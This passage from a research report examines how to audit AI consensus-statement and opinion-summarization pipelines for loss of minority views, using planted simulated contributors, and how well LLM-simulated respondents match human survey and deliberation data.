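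The cluster's influence therefore depends on how many other people prefer the bridging statement. If each of the four has an independent 30% chance of preferring it, the bridging statement beats the majority statement in 35% of these groups. If the chance is 50%, it wins in 69%. The planted positions don't determine this willingness to compromise, so the auditor has to set it separately and test more than one value. In a single vote of all 200 contributors, the bridging statement would need support from 71 of the 170 majority members, or 42%, to win.

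The machine picks its winners from the 16 candidates using predictions of these votes. If the reward model wrongly predicts that the planted member prefers the majority statement to the bridging one, the bridging statement loses 3–2 before anyone sees it.

### How much weight the minority had

To measure minority influence, Tessler and colleagues scored each opinion and group statement by its position between agreement and disagreement. For each question, they computed embeddings of two short sentences, one agreeing with a proposal and one opposing it, and projected each text onto the line between them. They then used regression to find the mixture of majority and minority opinions that best predicted the scores of the group statements.

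For example, if four members' opinions score 0 and the fifth member's scores 1, a statement that scores 0.2 gives the fifth member a weight of 0.2, which is proportional to their share of the group. In the data, the minority made up 29% of a group on average. Its average weight was 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, with a standard error of 0.03. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the initial statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority.

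This is good evidence that dissenting opinions, and probably critiques, affect where a statement stands. It doesn't show which of the minority's points survived, because the score measures only a text's position between two sides. "Family matters, but so does freedom" could receive the same score as a statement that gives a precise condition for raising family duty. The planted reason and exception could disappear without changing the weight. The score is also only an approximate measure of stance. Members' scores correlated at 0.64 with their own ratings of the proposal, so the scores accounted for 41% of the variation in the ratings.

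The averages also hide differences between groups. A weight of 0.29 could mean that every minority had about that much influence, or that half had none and half had 0.58. An average minority of 29% also implies that many groups had two dissenters in five, whereas in the running example, about 70% of the groups with any planted members have only one. An auditor should therefore report results for lone dissenters separately.

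The extra weight after revision depends on what dissenters write in their critiques. A simulated contributor who names every missing proposition gives the machine an easier task than a person who writes "fine, I suppose". The auditor can measure this effect by running the revision stage with detailed critiques from the planted members, with vague ones, and with none.

### A guarantee for every coalition

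Chooi and colleagues object that a result that holds on average does not guarantee the minority anything in a particular deliberation. They propose choosing statements from the proportional veto core, which Moulin introduced in 1981. The core contains the statements that no coalition of voters can block. A coalition with a share *s* of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer a fraction greater than 1 − *s* of the alternatives to it.

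In a group of five, each member has a share of 20%. With 16 candidates, one member can block a statement if they prefer at least 13 others to it (0.8 × 16 = 12.8), so they can rule out their three least favourite. One way to find a statement in the core is to let each member strike out three candidates in turn, which leaves one. A statement that four members rank first and the fifth ranks last wins under the Schulze method but cannot win under the veto rule.

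The two approaches also treat similar candidates differently. Tessler and colleagues chose the Schulze method partly because near-identical statements don't split the vote. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes 99 neutral statements, which everyone considers interchangeable, and one statement that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method selects it, because the 99 neutral statements count for no more than a single neutral statement would. The veto rule lets a minority with more than 1% of the vote block the insult, because its members prefer the other 99% of the statements.

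The guarantee is weak when there are few candidates. To block the majority statement in the three-statement vote above, a lone member would have to prefer three others to it, but there are only two. The same problem arises if the members themselves rank only four winners, so the veto would have to apply earlier, to the 16 candidates. The veto also cannot add a view that the candidates lack. If all 16 ignore family duty, the winner will too, even if the planted member strikes out three of them.

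Chooi and colleagues therefore define the guarantee over all the statements a generator might produce, weighted by their probability. They allow a tolerance ε, so that a coalition with a share *s* of the group can block a statement only if it prefers more than 1 − *s* + ε of the possible statements to it. Drawing ln(1/δ) ÷ ε statements is enough to include an unblocked one with probability 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and a probability of 95%, that is 30 statements. With only 16, ε must be about 0.19 to keep the same probability. At that tolerance, one member of a group of five could block a statement only if they preferred nearly 99% of the possible statements to it.

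Identifying the unblocked statement takes more work than generating it. The researchers' method draws a large set of statements and asks randomly chosen voters to remove their least favourite, one at a time, until one statement remains. The number of statements required doesn't grow with the population, but grows roughly with 1 ÷ ε². For the same 10% tolerance and 95% probability, their formula gives a worst-case figure of about 10,800 statements, though far fewer were enough in practice.

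They tested the idea on simulated voters, giving each method only 20 of the 100 voters and 20 of the 100 statements. They then calculated the smallest ε at which no coalition of the full 100 voters could block the chosen statement, so 0 is ideal. The Schulze method did worst on abortion, where its average ε was 0.0108, compared with 0.0008 for a veto-based rule. On the same topic, choosing the statement with the most first-place rankings gave 0.0865, worse than picking at random (0.0609). The Schulze method's average was more than ten times the veto rule's, but it amounted to ignoring about one voter in a hundred. The objection to the method is therefore stronger as a point about what it guarantees than about how it typically performs.

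The researchers also asked a language model to write a new common-ground statement. The table gives the average ε on abortion for a mixed group of voters and for an all-conservative group.

| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto-based choice | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Model given 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| Model given 20 statements and the voters' rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
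| Model given descriptions of the voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

On abortion, a model that had read 20 statements wrote something less acceptable for the conservative group than a random pick. Chooi and colleagues had predicted such a problem because developers train these models to suit the general population. Abortion was an extreme case, and a model given the same information did better than a random pick on the other five topics. The abortion result is still a good reason to run the audit with the two groups' values swapped.

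### Choosing each word for the least satisfied member

The Habermas Machine generates complete statements and then votes on them. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply a fairness rule while the statement is still being written. For each group member, they prompt a language model with that member's opinion and measure the probability it assigns to each possible next token. A statement fits a member well if its tokens are probable under that member's prompt.

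Suppose one statement has an average log-probability of −0.5 for each of the four majority members and −2.5 for the planted member, while another has −1.2 and −1.4 for the same members. The first has the better group average, −0.9 against −1.24, but Blair and Larson's rule selects the second because its worst score is higher. There are too many possible statements to check them all, so their search keeps a few partial sentences, extends each one and discards those whose worst score for any member is lowest.

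One comparison of methods used three issues and sets of opinions from the Habermas Machine data, and measured perplexity for the worst-served member. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. The search averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for picking the best of four ordinary samples, 9.67 for a version of the Habermas Machine built by prompting a newer model, and 15.69 for the original machine's statements.

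The comparison is biased toward the search, which optimized the same measure used to score it. The original machine also used a different language model from the one that did the scoring. Picking the best of four used the measure too, so it is a fairer comparison, and the search still did much better. But the measure may not track agreement closely. When Blair and Larson checked it against 42 people's ratings of statements about abortion, the correlation was somewhat low, though it rose when the model was given more of each person's opinion. A bland sentence could also score well because its words are predictable under everyone's prompt.

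Blair and Larson prove that if the system draws one statement at random, with probabilities set to maximize the product of the members' expected satisfaction, no coalition could do better with its proportional share of the probability. Suppose four members care only about the majority statement and one, the planted member, cares only about the minority statement. The product is then *p*⁴(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the majority statement. It is largest at *p* = 0.8, which gives the planted member's statement a 20% chance. The guarantee applies only before the draw, however, and four times out of five the published text would contain nothing for the planted member. Blair and Larson have no such guarantee for a single statement chosen without a lottery.

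### Failure to write and failure to choose

An auditor who sees only the final statement cannot tell whether the machine never wrote the minority's point or included it in a candidate statement that wasn't selected. The auditor should save all the candidates, the predicted rankings, the members' own rankings and the critiques, and have a blinded reader score each candidate for the three propositions. A proposition missing from every candidate was lost in generation, while one that appears in at least one candidate but not in the winner was lost in selection.

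The following results are invented. They describe 100 groups, each with one planted member whose opinion contained all three propositions. The machine wrote four sets of 16 candidate statements for each group.

| Texts examined | Groups with the stance | Groups with the reason | Groups with the exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the 64 candidates | 92 | 70 | 15 |
| At least one of the four predicted winners | 61 | 30 | 4 |
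| The initial statement | 38 | 12 | 1 |
| The revised statement | 55 | 31 | 20 |

The machine includes the minority's stance in at least one candidate statement in 92 groups, which is nearly all of them, but the initial statement omits it in 54 of those 92. The stance is therefore mostly lost when a candidate is selected, so the developer should look first at the voting rule and the reward model. The exception is missing from every candidate in 85 groups, so no voting rule could have restored it there. The critiques help restore both the stance and the exception, but still only a fifth of the revised statements include the exception.

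The auditor can narrow down the cause with two further runs. The first replaces the predicted rankings with the simulated members' actual rankings and repeats the Schulze vote. If the bridging statement now wins, the reward model's predictions were wrong for at least one member. The second adds a good bridging statement, written by hand, as a seventeenth candidate. If this statement loses even with the actual rankings, a better generator will help only if it can write something that more of the majority will accept.

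A statement can lose the vote because the other four people understand the planted member's view and reject it. In that case, a pipeline that uses majority rule has worked correctly. A developer who requires the output to cover the minority view needs a different voting rule or a separate account of the dissent.

The winning statement may also mention the minority's point too vaguely to commit anyone to anything. "The assistant should respect the user's choice while recognizing the importance of family" might please all five members because each reads it differently. To test this, the auditor gives the statement to several readers and asks what the assistant should do in particular cases, such as the job abroad, the sister who needs help with their father, and the parent who abused the user. If the readers' answers differ widely, the wording is vague. If they agree that the assistant should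 mention duty in the first two cases but not the third, the statement has kept both the stance and the exception. The auditor needs to check separately whether the statement conveys the minority's reason, because a reader can predict the right behaviour without learning that the minority considers the duty binding.

### Letting agents add what is missing

*Habermolt* describes a possible remedy for generation failures. Each user's AI agent reads all the opinions in a deliberation and can add a candidate statement if it thinks an important position is missing. All the agents then rank the candidates, and the Schulze method picks the winner. In the running example, the planted member's agent could add the bridging statement if nobody else had written it.

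The vote doesn't immediately reflect what agents think of a newly added statement. Agents that have already ranked the candidates don't rank the new one until they return, so the platform places it in the middle of each existing ranking in the meantime. Suppose four agents prefer the majority statement to the minority statement, and one prefers the minority statement. When the bridging statement is added, the platform puts it between the other two in all five rankings. These are the rankings from the first vote above, so the majority statement wins 4–1, even if two of the four would prefer the bridging statement. The auditor should check the result both before and after the agents update their rankings.

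The developers compared the platform's procedure with nine others on ten deliberations. For each agent, a judge model decided whether a method's statement represented that agent's user better than a statement from a single call to a language model. The platform's statements won 62% of these comparisons according to one judge and 93% according to another. When the developers generated candidates that favoured distinctive minority positions and let the agents rank them, the winning candidates beat the single-call statement in only 14% and 23% of comparisons.

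Those figures don't measure minority recovery, because the score only counts how many agents a statement suits better than the alternative. A statement that does so for four agents in five scores 80%, regardless of how well it suits the fifth. The low scores for minority-leaning candidates may only mean that most agents disagreed with them. Still, the scores suggest that filling the pool with minority positions isn't enough, since the agents choose among the candidates and most agents don't represent the minority.

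The comparison also showed a trade-off between wide appeal and precision. The two judges scored statements from 1 to 5 on how easily an official could act on them. The platform's winners averaged 2.2 and 1.5, while statements from a single model told to be specific averaged 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed sharply about whether those specific statements represented the users, with win rates of 26% and 87%, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys describe their platform as something like a popularity contest that can favour bland statements nobody objects to.

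An agent can add a missing position only if it has information that someone holds it. Opinions within a deliberation were more alike when agents wrote them from stored profiles (average similarity 0.745) than when they wrote them after a fresh interview (0.649, from only 33 opinions). In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. If the planted member's agent writes the standard opinion, the cluster's view is lost before the generator runs or the vote takes place.

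Low and Duys also warn that people could game the platform by sending in several agents or pushing their agent towards a more extreme position. An auditor can plant this behaviour. If each of the 30 planted contributors registered two agents, the cluster would control 60 of 230 rankings, or 26%, and the bridging statement would need support from only 56 of the 170 majority members instead of 71. If the statement won because of the extra rankings, a developer might wrongly credit the pipeline with finding common ground.

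## How realistic simulated contributors are

The auditor in the running example knows that 30 contributors want the assistant to bring up family duty. A real person with that view might express it badly, contradict it two questions later or drop it when someone objects. Five kinds of realism matter because simulated contributors do these things more often or less often than real people, which affects how well a pipeline scores.

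| Kind of realism | What should match people | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Answer distribution | The share of the population that gives each answer | Votes and comparisons |
| Variation within groups | How much people with the same background or values differ | Clustering and batch summaries |
| Links between answers | How well one answer predicts a person's other answers | Methods that estimate reliability or find groups |
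| Wording | How clearly, and at what length, people state a view | Summaries and consensus statements |
| Behaviour over several rounds | How often people change position, and why | Critiques and revised statements |

A model that simulates people realistically in one respect may not do so in others. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models with people on eleven tests. A Qwen model came closest to the human distribution of answers on one personality questionnaire, but on another it contradicted itself more often than any other model.

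### Answer distributions

Simulated respondents can predict average answers fairly well. In a preregistered test, *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) compared simulated and human answers to 22 new survey questions. Ranking the questions by simulated average gave roughly the same order as ranking them by human average (a rank correlation of 0.71), and 14 of the 22 simulated averages were within 0.10 of the human average on a scale from 0 to 1. But the simulated respondents agreed with one another more than people did, and an average does not show whether anyone gave the less common answers.

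In a pilot for *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (October 2026), researchers had each persona pick one answer to each of 964 survey questions. Often, most personas picked the same option, and many options got no picks. Each persona had only one demographic attribute, such as being female, which probably made this worse. Some empty options are normal in small samples. If 2% of a population gives an answer, there is about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) that nobody in a sample of 30 real people will give it. But the results came closer to human data when each persona stated a percentage for every option and the researchers averaged them. *Necessary for What?* (2026) also warns that drawing one answer per respondent can turn a common attitude into near-unanimity.

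An auditor who needs individual votes can still ask the model for percentages and have a program draw each contributor's answer from them. An option with 5% support would then get about ten votes from 200 contributors.

Newer models and longer persona descriptions have not solved the problem. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* put eight policy questions to 640 Korean personas with full life stories, using GPT-6-sol as its main model. On housing support, 98% of the personas chose a policy that 53% of the Korean public preferred to the alternative. The personas' answers differed from the public's by an average of 31 percentage points, compared with 30 points when the prompt gave only four demographic facts and 41 points when it included no persona description. The life stories therefore did not improve the average fit beyond what the four facts achieved. The researchers' two-option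 format does not appear to explain the gap, which remained about as large when the personas answered the original human survey, which offered more choices.

A planted minority avoids some of this trouble because the auditor sets its size and position. The auditor has less control over anything left to the model, such as how strongly the other 170 contributors oppose the minority.

### Variation within groups

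The Korean personas also varied too little within each demographic group. Two people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same top two options from the original questionnaire 4 to 8% of the time, while two matching personas did so 46 to 47% of the time. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson that found a similar lack of variation when researchers told models to answer as members of minority groups.

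*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) describes what looks like the opposite problem, in which models exaggerate the differences between groups. In a large US survey, political views explained about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60 to 69% in the simulated data. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% in the survey and up to 67% in the simulated data.

Both problems can occur together. If nearly every simulated conservative gives one answer and nearly every simulated liberal gives another, there is little variation within either group, and politics explains most of the variation that remains. Adding more personas to each group would not fix this, because they would give the same answers.

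Whether a model will exaggerate or shrink a particular difference between groups is hard to predict. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, asked models to rate how harmful various claims would be, answering as men and as women. For claims about abortion, an early version of GPT-3.5 exaggerated the human gender gap by 1.14 rating points, while GPT-4 understated it by 0.89. Those models are old, but the Korean study found a related problem in current ones. In 110 comparisons where one demographic group in the human survey favoured a policy more than another, GPT-6-sol's personas differed in the same direction 49 times and in the opposite direction 51 times.

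The evidence is weakest for small groups. *Necessary for What?* examined only group differences that its human survey could support, which excluded many small groups. The paper acknowledges that the flattening may be worse for these groups.

### Links between a person's answers

Choi and colleagues tested whether a simulator can reproduce the relationships between variables in a survey as well as its averages. In the survey, 1,466 South Koreans judged 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. The researchers trained a small language model on 74 of these people and had it predict the answers of the other 1,392. They scored how well each person told true claims from false ones, then calculated how strongly that score correlated with 12 characteristics, including age, education and faith in intuition.

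The simulated and human results agreed at 0.85, on a measure where 1 means identical correlations. Among the 215 conservatives, agreement fell to 0.40. Conservatives made up about 15% of the people being predicted, the same share as the planted cluster in the running example. An overall check would not have shown how badly the simulator did for them.

Choi and colleagues call the drop only "suggestive", because the 95% interval for conservatives runs from 0.00 to 0.65. Correlations among 215 people are noisier than among 1,392, so agreement would probably fall somewhat even if the simulator worked equally well for everyone. Repeating the calculation on random groups of 215 would show how much of the drop is due to sample size. But a real difference would not be surprising, because a training sample of 74 probably included only about 11 conservatives.

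Language models also tend to be more consistent than people. Chidichimo and colleagues found that people gave the same answer to duplicate personality questions about 73% of the time. Seven of the nine models did so more often, and one reached 99%. When a question about values was reworded, people kept their answer about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models always did. The ninth, Llama 4 Scout, shows that a model can repeat its answers without being coherent. It gave the same answer to duplicate questions 93% of the time, but it accepted both of two opposite statements, or rejected both, 21% of the time, compared with 8% for people.

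An auditor may not need a language model to simulate votes. Chidichimo and colleagues also generated answers with two simple statistical programs. One drew each answer separately from the human frequencies, and the other, a Gaussian copula, also approximately preserved the correlations between answers. Both reproduced the frequencies closely, but the average error in the correlations between personality traits was 0.170 for the first program and 0.040 for the copula. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* cites a study in which a copula matched the best language-model respondents. An auditor with real survey answers could generate a background population this way and give 30 of its members the planted positions.

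### How people write minority views

The wording of contributions matters most when a pipeline summarizes them, but most of these studies compare answers to multiple-choice questions. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) has the best numbers on how simulated people argue. It uses an automated 0-to-4 score for qualities such as justification and respect. Simulated discussions averaged 2.94, and human contributions to a European deliberative event averaged 2.98. The simulated scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.13, compared with 0.43 for the human scores.

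Averaging may partly explain that difference. The simulated scores appear to be for whole sessions, in which five agents each spoke twice. If the human scores are for single contributions, they would be expected to vary more, because averaging ten independent contributions divides the standard deviation by √10. A standard deviation of 0.13 across sessions would then correspond to about 0.41 across single contributions. The difference in tone is clearer, because the simulated discussions contained almost no disrespect, vulgarity or sarcasm. A real contributor might write "oh sure, let mum rot", and a summarizer would have to recognize the sarcasm to see that this supports family duty.

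Simulated contributors can also be too balanced. Over three rounds of debate in the Korean study, the agents nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. A planted contributor who writes "family duty is binding, although personal freedom also matters" may be easier to understand than a sarcastic person, but a summarizer could misread them as undecided.

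### Behaviour over several rounds

Studies of simulated discussion seem to disagree about whether agents converge. Flechtner analysed 1,980 runs, two-thirds of which included a discussion, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, and measured the average distance between participants' survey answers. People started 18.8 apart and moved 1.2 closer. Agents started about 6.5 apart and moved 0.3 to 0.4 further apart. The agents had little disagreement to resolve because they all had the same instructions and no personas.

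Wan and colleagues, by contrast, gave their agents opposing stances. These agents did converge and ended up agreeing more than people do in real online discussions. Their final positions tended to reflect the underlying model's leanings.

The Korean study tested whether agents change their minds because of one another's arguments. Groups of six agents, three on each side, debated for three rounds, and 35 to 50% of the agents changed sides. When the researchers repeated the exercise without letting agents see the others' writing, the groups in five of six models ended with nearly the same average split as before. So most of the movement didn't depend on persuasion by other agents.

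The same researchers recreated a 2017 deliberation on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among participants who chose a side, support for resuming was 59.3% before the final three-day session and 59.2% after it. The simulated debates, which were much shorter, moved support by up to 18 points and ended with a majority against resuming for all six models. The models gave the correct real-world result when asked directly, so a lack of that information doesn't explain the mismatch.

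More varied personas do not necessarily make discussions more realistic. In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner sorted real assembly participants into five clusters per topic and wrote one persona for each cluster. This raised the personas' starting distance to 27.7, compared with 18.8 for the human participants. The humans came to agree more on which policies they preferred, but the personas came to agree only on the considerations behind those preferences.

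### What improves fidelity

Small changes to the prompt can help considerably. In Choi and colleagues' study, an untrained model's agreement with the human correlations was 0.56 when it was asked about all 36 claims at once and 0.80 when it was asked about one claim at a time. The 0.80 result nearly matched the trained model's 0.85 without using any human answers. In the Korean debates, a one-line reminder of each agent's starting position sharply reduced the number of agents that switched sides.

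Information about real people can make simulated contributors more realistic, depending on the source of the information and the model. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* wrote personas from people's demographics and their answers to 80% of the questions in a US survey, then predicted group answers to the remaining questions. The average error was 0.134, compared with 0.149 when the model received a single demographic fact, and the advantage was largest for small groups. Personas based on film reviews or shopping histories were usually no better than a single demographic fact. Chidichimo and colleagues found that adding earlier answers and a summary of each person's self-description made Gemini's and Claude's predictions more accurate but seemed to make Mistral's slightly worse. Interviews may work better still. Choi and colleagues cite a study that gave a model transcripts of two-hour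 interviews and predicted participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers.

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on survey data, has had mixed results. Choi and colleagues' best model also came closest to the human distribution of scores. But when they trained the same model on the same 74 people and had it write its answers as text instead of choosing among fixed categories, agreement with the human correlations dropped from 0.85 to 0.60. Each result comes from one training run. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), fine-tuning reduced variety further, and the best fine-tuned model kept only half of the human spread. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, fine-tuning on an earlier wave of the survey helped the model identify which questions divide people most, but it still understated how much they disagree.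 *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation* (2026) presents another training method that better captures the spread of answers, though its detailed comparison covers only two questions.

Researchers can also use a small human sample to correct the simulated average for each question. This leaves each simulated person's answers unchanged, so it doesn't make the contributors more realistic. An audit needs those individual answers, so the correction is of little use here.

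### Which way the errors push the result

A planted cluster that is too uniform and articulate usually makes recovery look easy. The earlier pipeline summarizes batches of 20 comments and includes any point that at least four of them make. When 27 comments give the planted reason, at least one batch summary almost always contains it. If half of those contributors supported family duty without explaining why, as real people might, only about 13 comments would give the reason, and every batch summary would omit it about 72% of the time. An audit with the uniform cluster would therefore pass a pipeline that would usually omit the reason when given real comments.

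A simulated majority with too little variety can also make the minority stand out. In the earlier *k*-means example, the method separates the comments by stance only if the distance between the two sides is more than about 1.9 times the spread of subjects. Suppose the distance is 1.5 times the spread in real comments, so the method mixes the minority with everyone else. If simulated comments have the same distance between the sides but half the spread of subjects, the distance is 3 times the spread and the method separates the sides.

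Contributors who abandon their position can make a sound pipeline appear to fail. If 12 of the 30 planted contributors switched to the majority's view during revision, the bridging statement would need support from 83 majority members instead of 71 to win a vote of all 200 contributors. If the statement lost, an auditor who hadn't checked for switching would blame the voting rule.

The bias can also go the other way, because simulated contributors may drift towards whichever position the model favours. If the model favours family duty, majority contributors will move towards the minority, and the pipeline will appear to have changed their minds. Running the audit again with the two groups' values swapped helps to detect this. As with slips, it is safer to use a program to set who changes position and when, at a rate taken from human data.

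The test is too hard when the simulated majority is more united than a real one. On the Korean housing question, 53% of people but 98% of personas chose the same policy. If the majority in the running example split 53 to 47 in favour of the reply that respects the user's choice, and the planted contributors still chose the duty reply 90% of the time, a reward model would put the duty reply ahead by 0.14 points. If the simulated majority instead chose the other reply 98% of the time, that reply would lead by 1.72 points. The auditor would then report that the pipeline had overridden the minority, even though with real people it would have ranked the minority's reply first.

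### How much realism an audit needs

One view is that an audit needs very little realism. Software testers routinely use inputs that no customer would send, because a program that mishandles a simple case has a bug. Similarly, a summarizer that omits a view 27 people state plainly seems unlikely to include it when they state it less clearly. Also, the more freedom a model has to make contributors realistic, the less certain the auditor can be about what each one believes.

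That argument fails if making the minority clearer can make the pipeline more likely to lose it. This probably isn't a problem for most summarizers, but it is for some pipelines. For example, a system might delete near-identical comments to stop organized campaigns from flooding a consultation. If a language model writes 27 similar paragraphs, the system may reduce them to one, even though it would have kept 27 differently worded comments from real people.

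Reliability weighting can have the same effect. Suppose two planted contributors and one majority contributor vote on a divisive item, and each gives their own group's answer. If all 200 contributors follow their group's position 90% of the time, the simplified Dawid-Skene model described earlier gives the two planted votes a combined weight of 2.09 and the majority vote 2.20, so the minority loses. If everyone follows their group only 75% of the time, the weights are 1.24 and 1.10, and the minority wins. The model counts disagreement with the consensus as error, and the planted contributors' disagreement is easier to detect when contributors are more consistent.

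The argument also assumes that the rest of the population is realistic. In the housing example, the pipeline dropped a clear minority cluster in favor of a united majority that exists only in the simulation. This result doesn't show that the pipeline would drop the cluster with real contributors.

An auditor can test whether a failure is likely to carry over to human contributors by repeating the audit with different levels of consistency, clarity and majority opposition. If the pipeline recovers the minority's views better as they become clearer, a failure at the clearest setting is strong evidence of a fault in the pipeline. If recovery gets worse as the views become clearer, or if the result depends on a nearly unanimous majority, the auditor needs human data before attributing the failure to the pipeline.

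A pass is harder to interpret. In the batch calculation above, the pipeline would almost always pass with 27 clear comments and usually fail with 13. Using a pass as evidence that a pipeline is safe for real minorities therefore requires much more realism than looking for bugs does, though not in every respect. For a vote count, the contributors' error rates and the majority's attitude matter far more than how anyone writes.

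### Checks against people

The most informative check replaces one part of the simulation at a time with human comments. The auditor can combine a simulated or human majority with a planted minority whose comments are written by a language model or by people. The table uses invented results for the running example to show how many of 100 final summaries contain the planted reason.

| | Minority comments written by a model | Minority comments written by people |
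|---|---|---|
| Simulated majority | 78 | 51 |
| Human majority | 70 | 34 |

Replacing only the simulated minority comments with human-written ones lowers recovery by 27 points, and replacing only the majority comments lowers it by 8. Replacing both lowers it by 44, more than the 35 points expected from adding the separate losses. The auditor would conclude that the model's clear writing had made the pipeline look much better than it was, and that the minority's human wording was even easier to overlook among real majority comments.

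In both human-majority runs, the auditor should ask the real contributors closed questions about the stance, the reason and the exception, and count any who already agree as part of the minority.

Getting people to write the minority's comments is more expensive. Ideally, the writers would actually hold the view. If one person in 20 accepts all three propositions, finding 30 writers means screening about 600 people. The auditor should record their positions with closed questions and ask for the comment before showing them the propositions, so that they don't copy the wording. Some will leave out the reason or the exception, which is useful information about how people write. The auditor then has to score each proposition against both the number of people who expressed it and the number who believe it.

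A cheaper option is to ask 30 people to argue for the three propositions in their own words. This adds natural variation in grammar, length and tone. But people working from a brief will probably mention every point, unlike the hesitant people in DeliberationBank's self-declared minority, so these comments may still be too easy to summarize.

The auditor can also check whether simulated and human data rank several pipelines in the same order. A developer who only wants to choose between pipelines may not need accurate recovery rates, because the ranking stays the same if every pipeline scores 30 points higher with simulated contributors. The preregistered survey test is somewhat encouraging because its simulated respondents ranked questions fairly well despite varying too little. But ranking survey questions is a different task from ranking pipelines, and the reliability-weighting example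 shows that the same change in contributors can help one method and harm another.

Agreement between two rankings of only a few pipelines is weak evidence, because unrelated rankings of three pipelines match exactly one time in six, and unrelated rankings of four match one time in 24. The auditor should repeat the comparison on several topics and allow for near-ties, since pipelines that score 71% and 73% may swap places by chance.

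*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) cites a proposal to run the same analysis on human and simulated data in parallel, after researchers found that simulated samples can match human averages but give different relationships between variables. For a planted-minority audit, this means comparing the effect of each change as well as the overall scores. If doubling the minority's size raises recovery by 40 points with simulated contributors but by 10 with people, a developer relying on the simulated data will underestimate how large a minority has to be to be recovered, even if both kinds of data favour the same pipeline.
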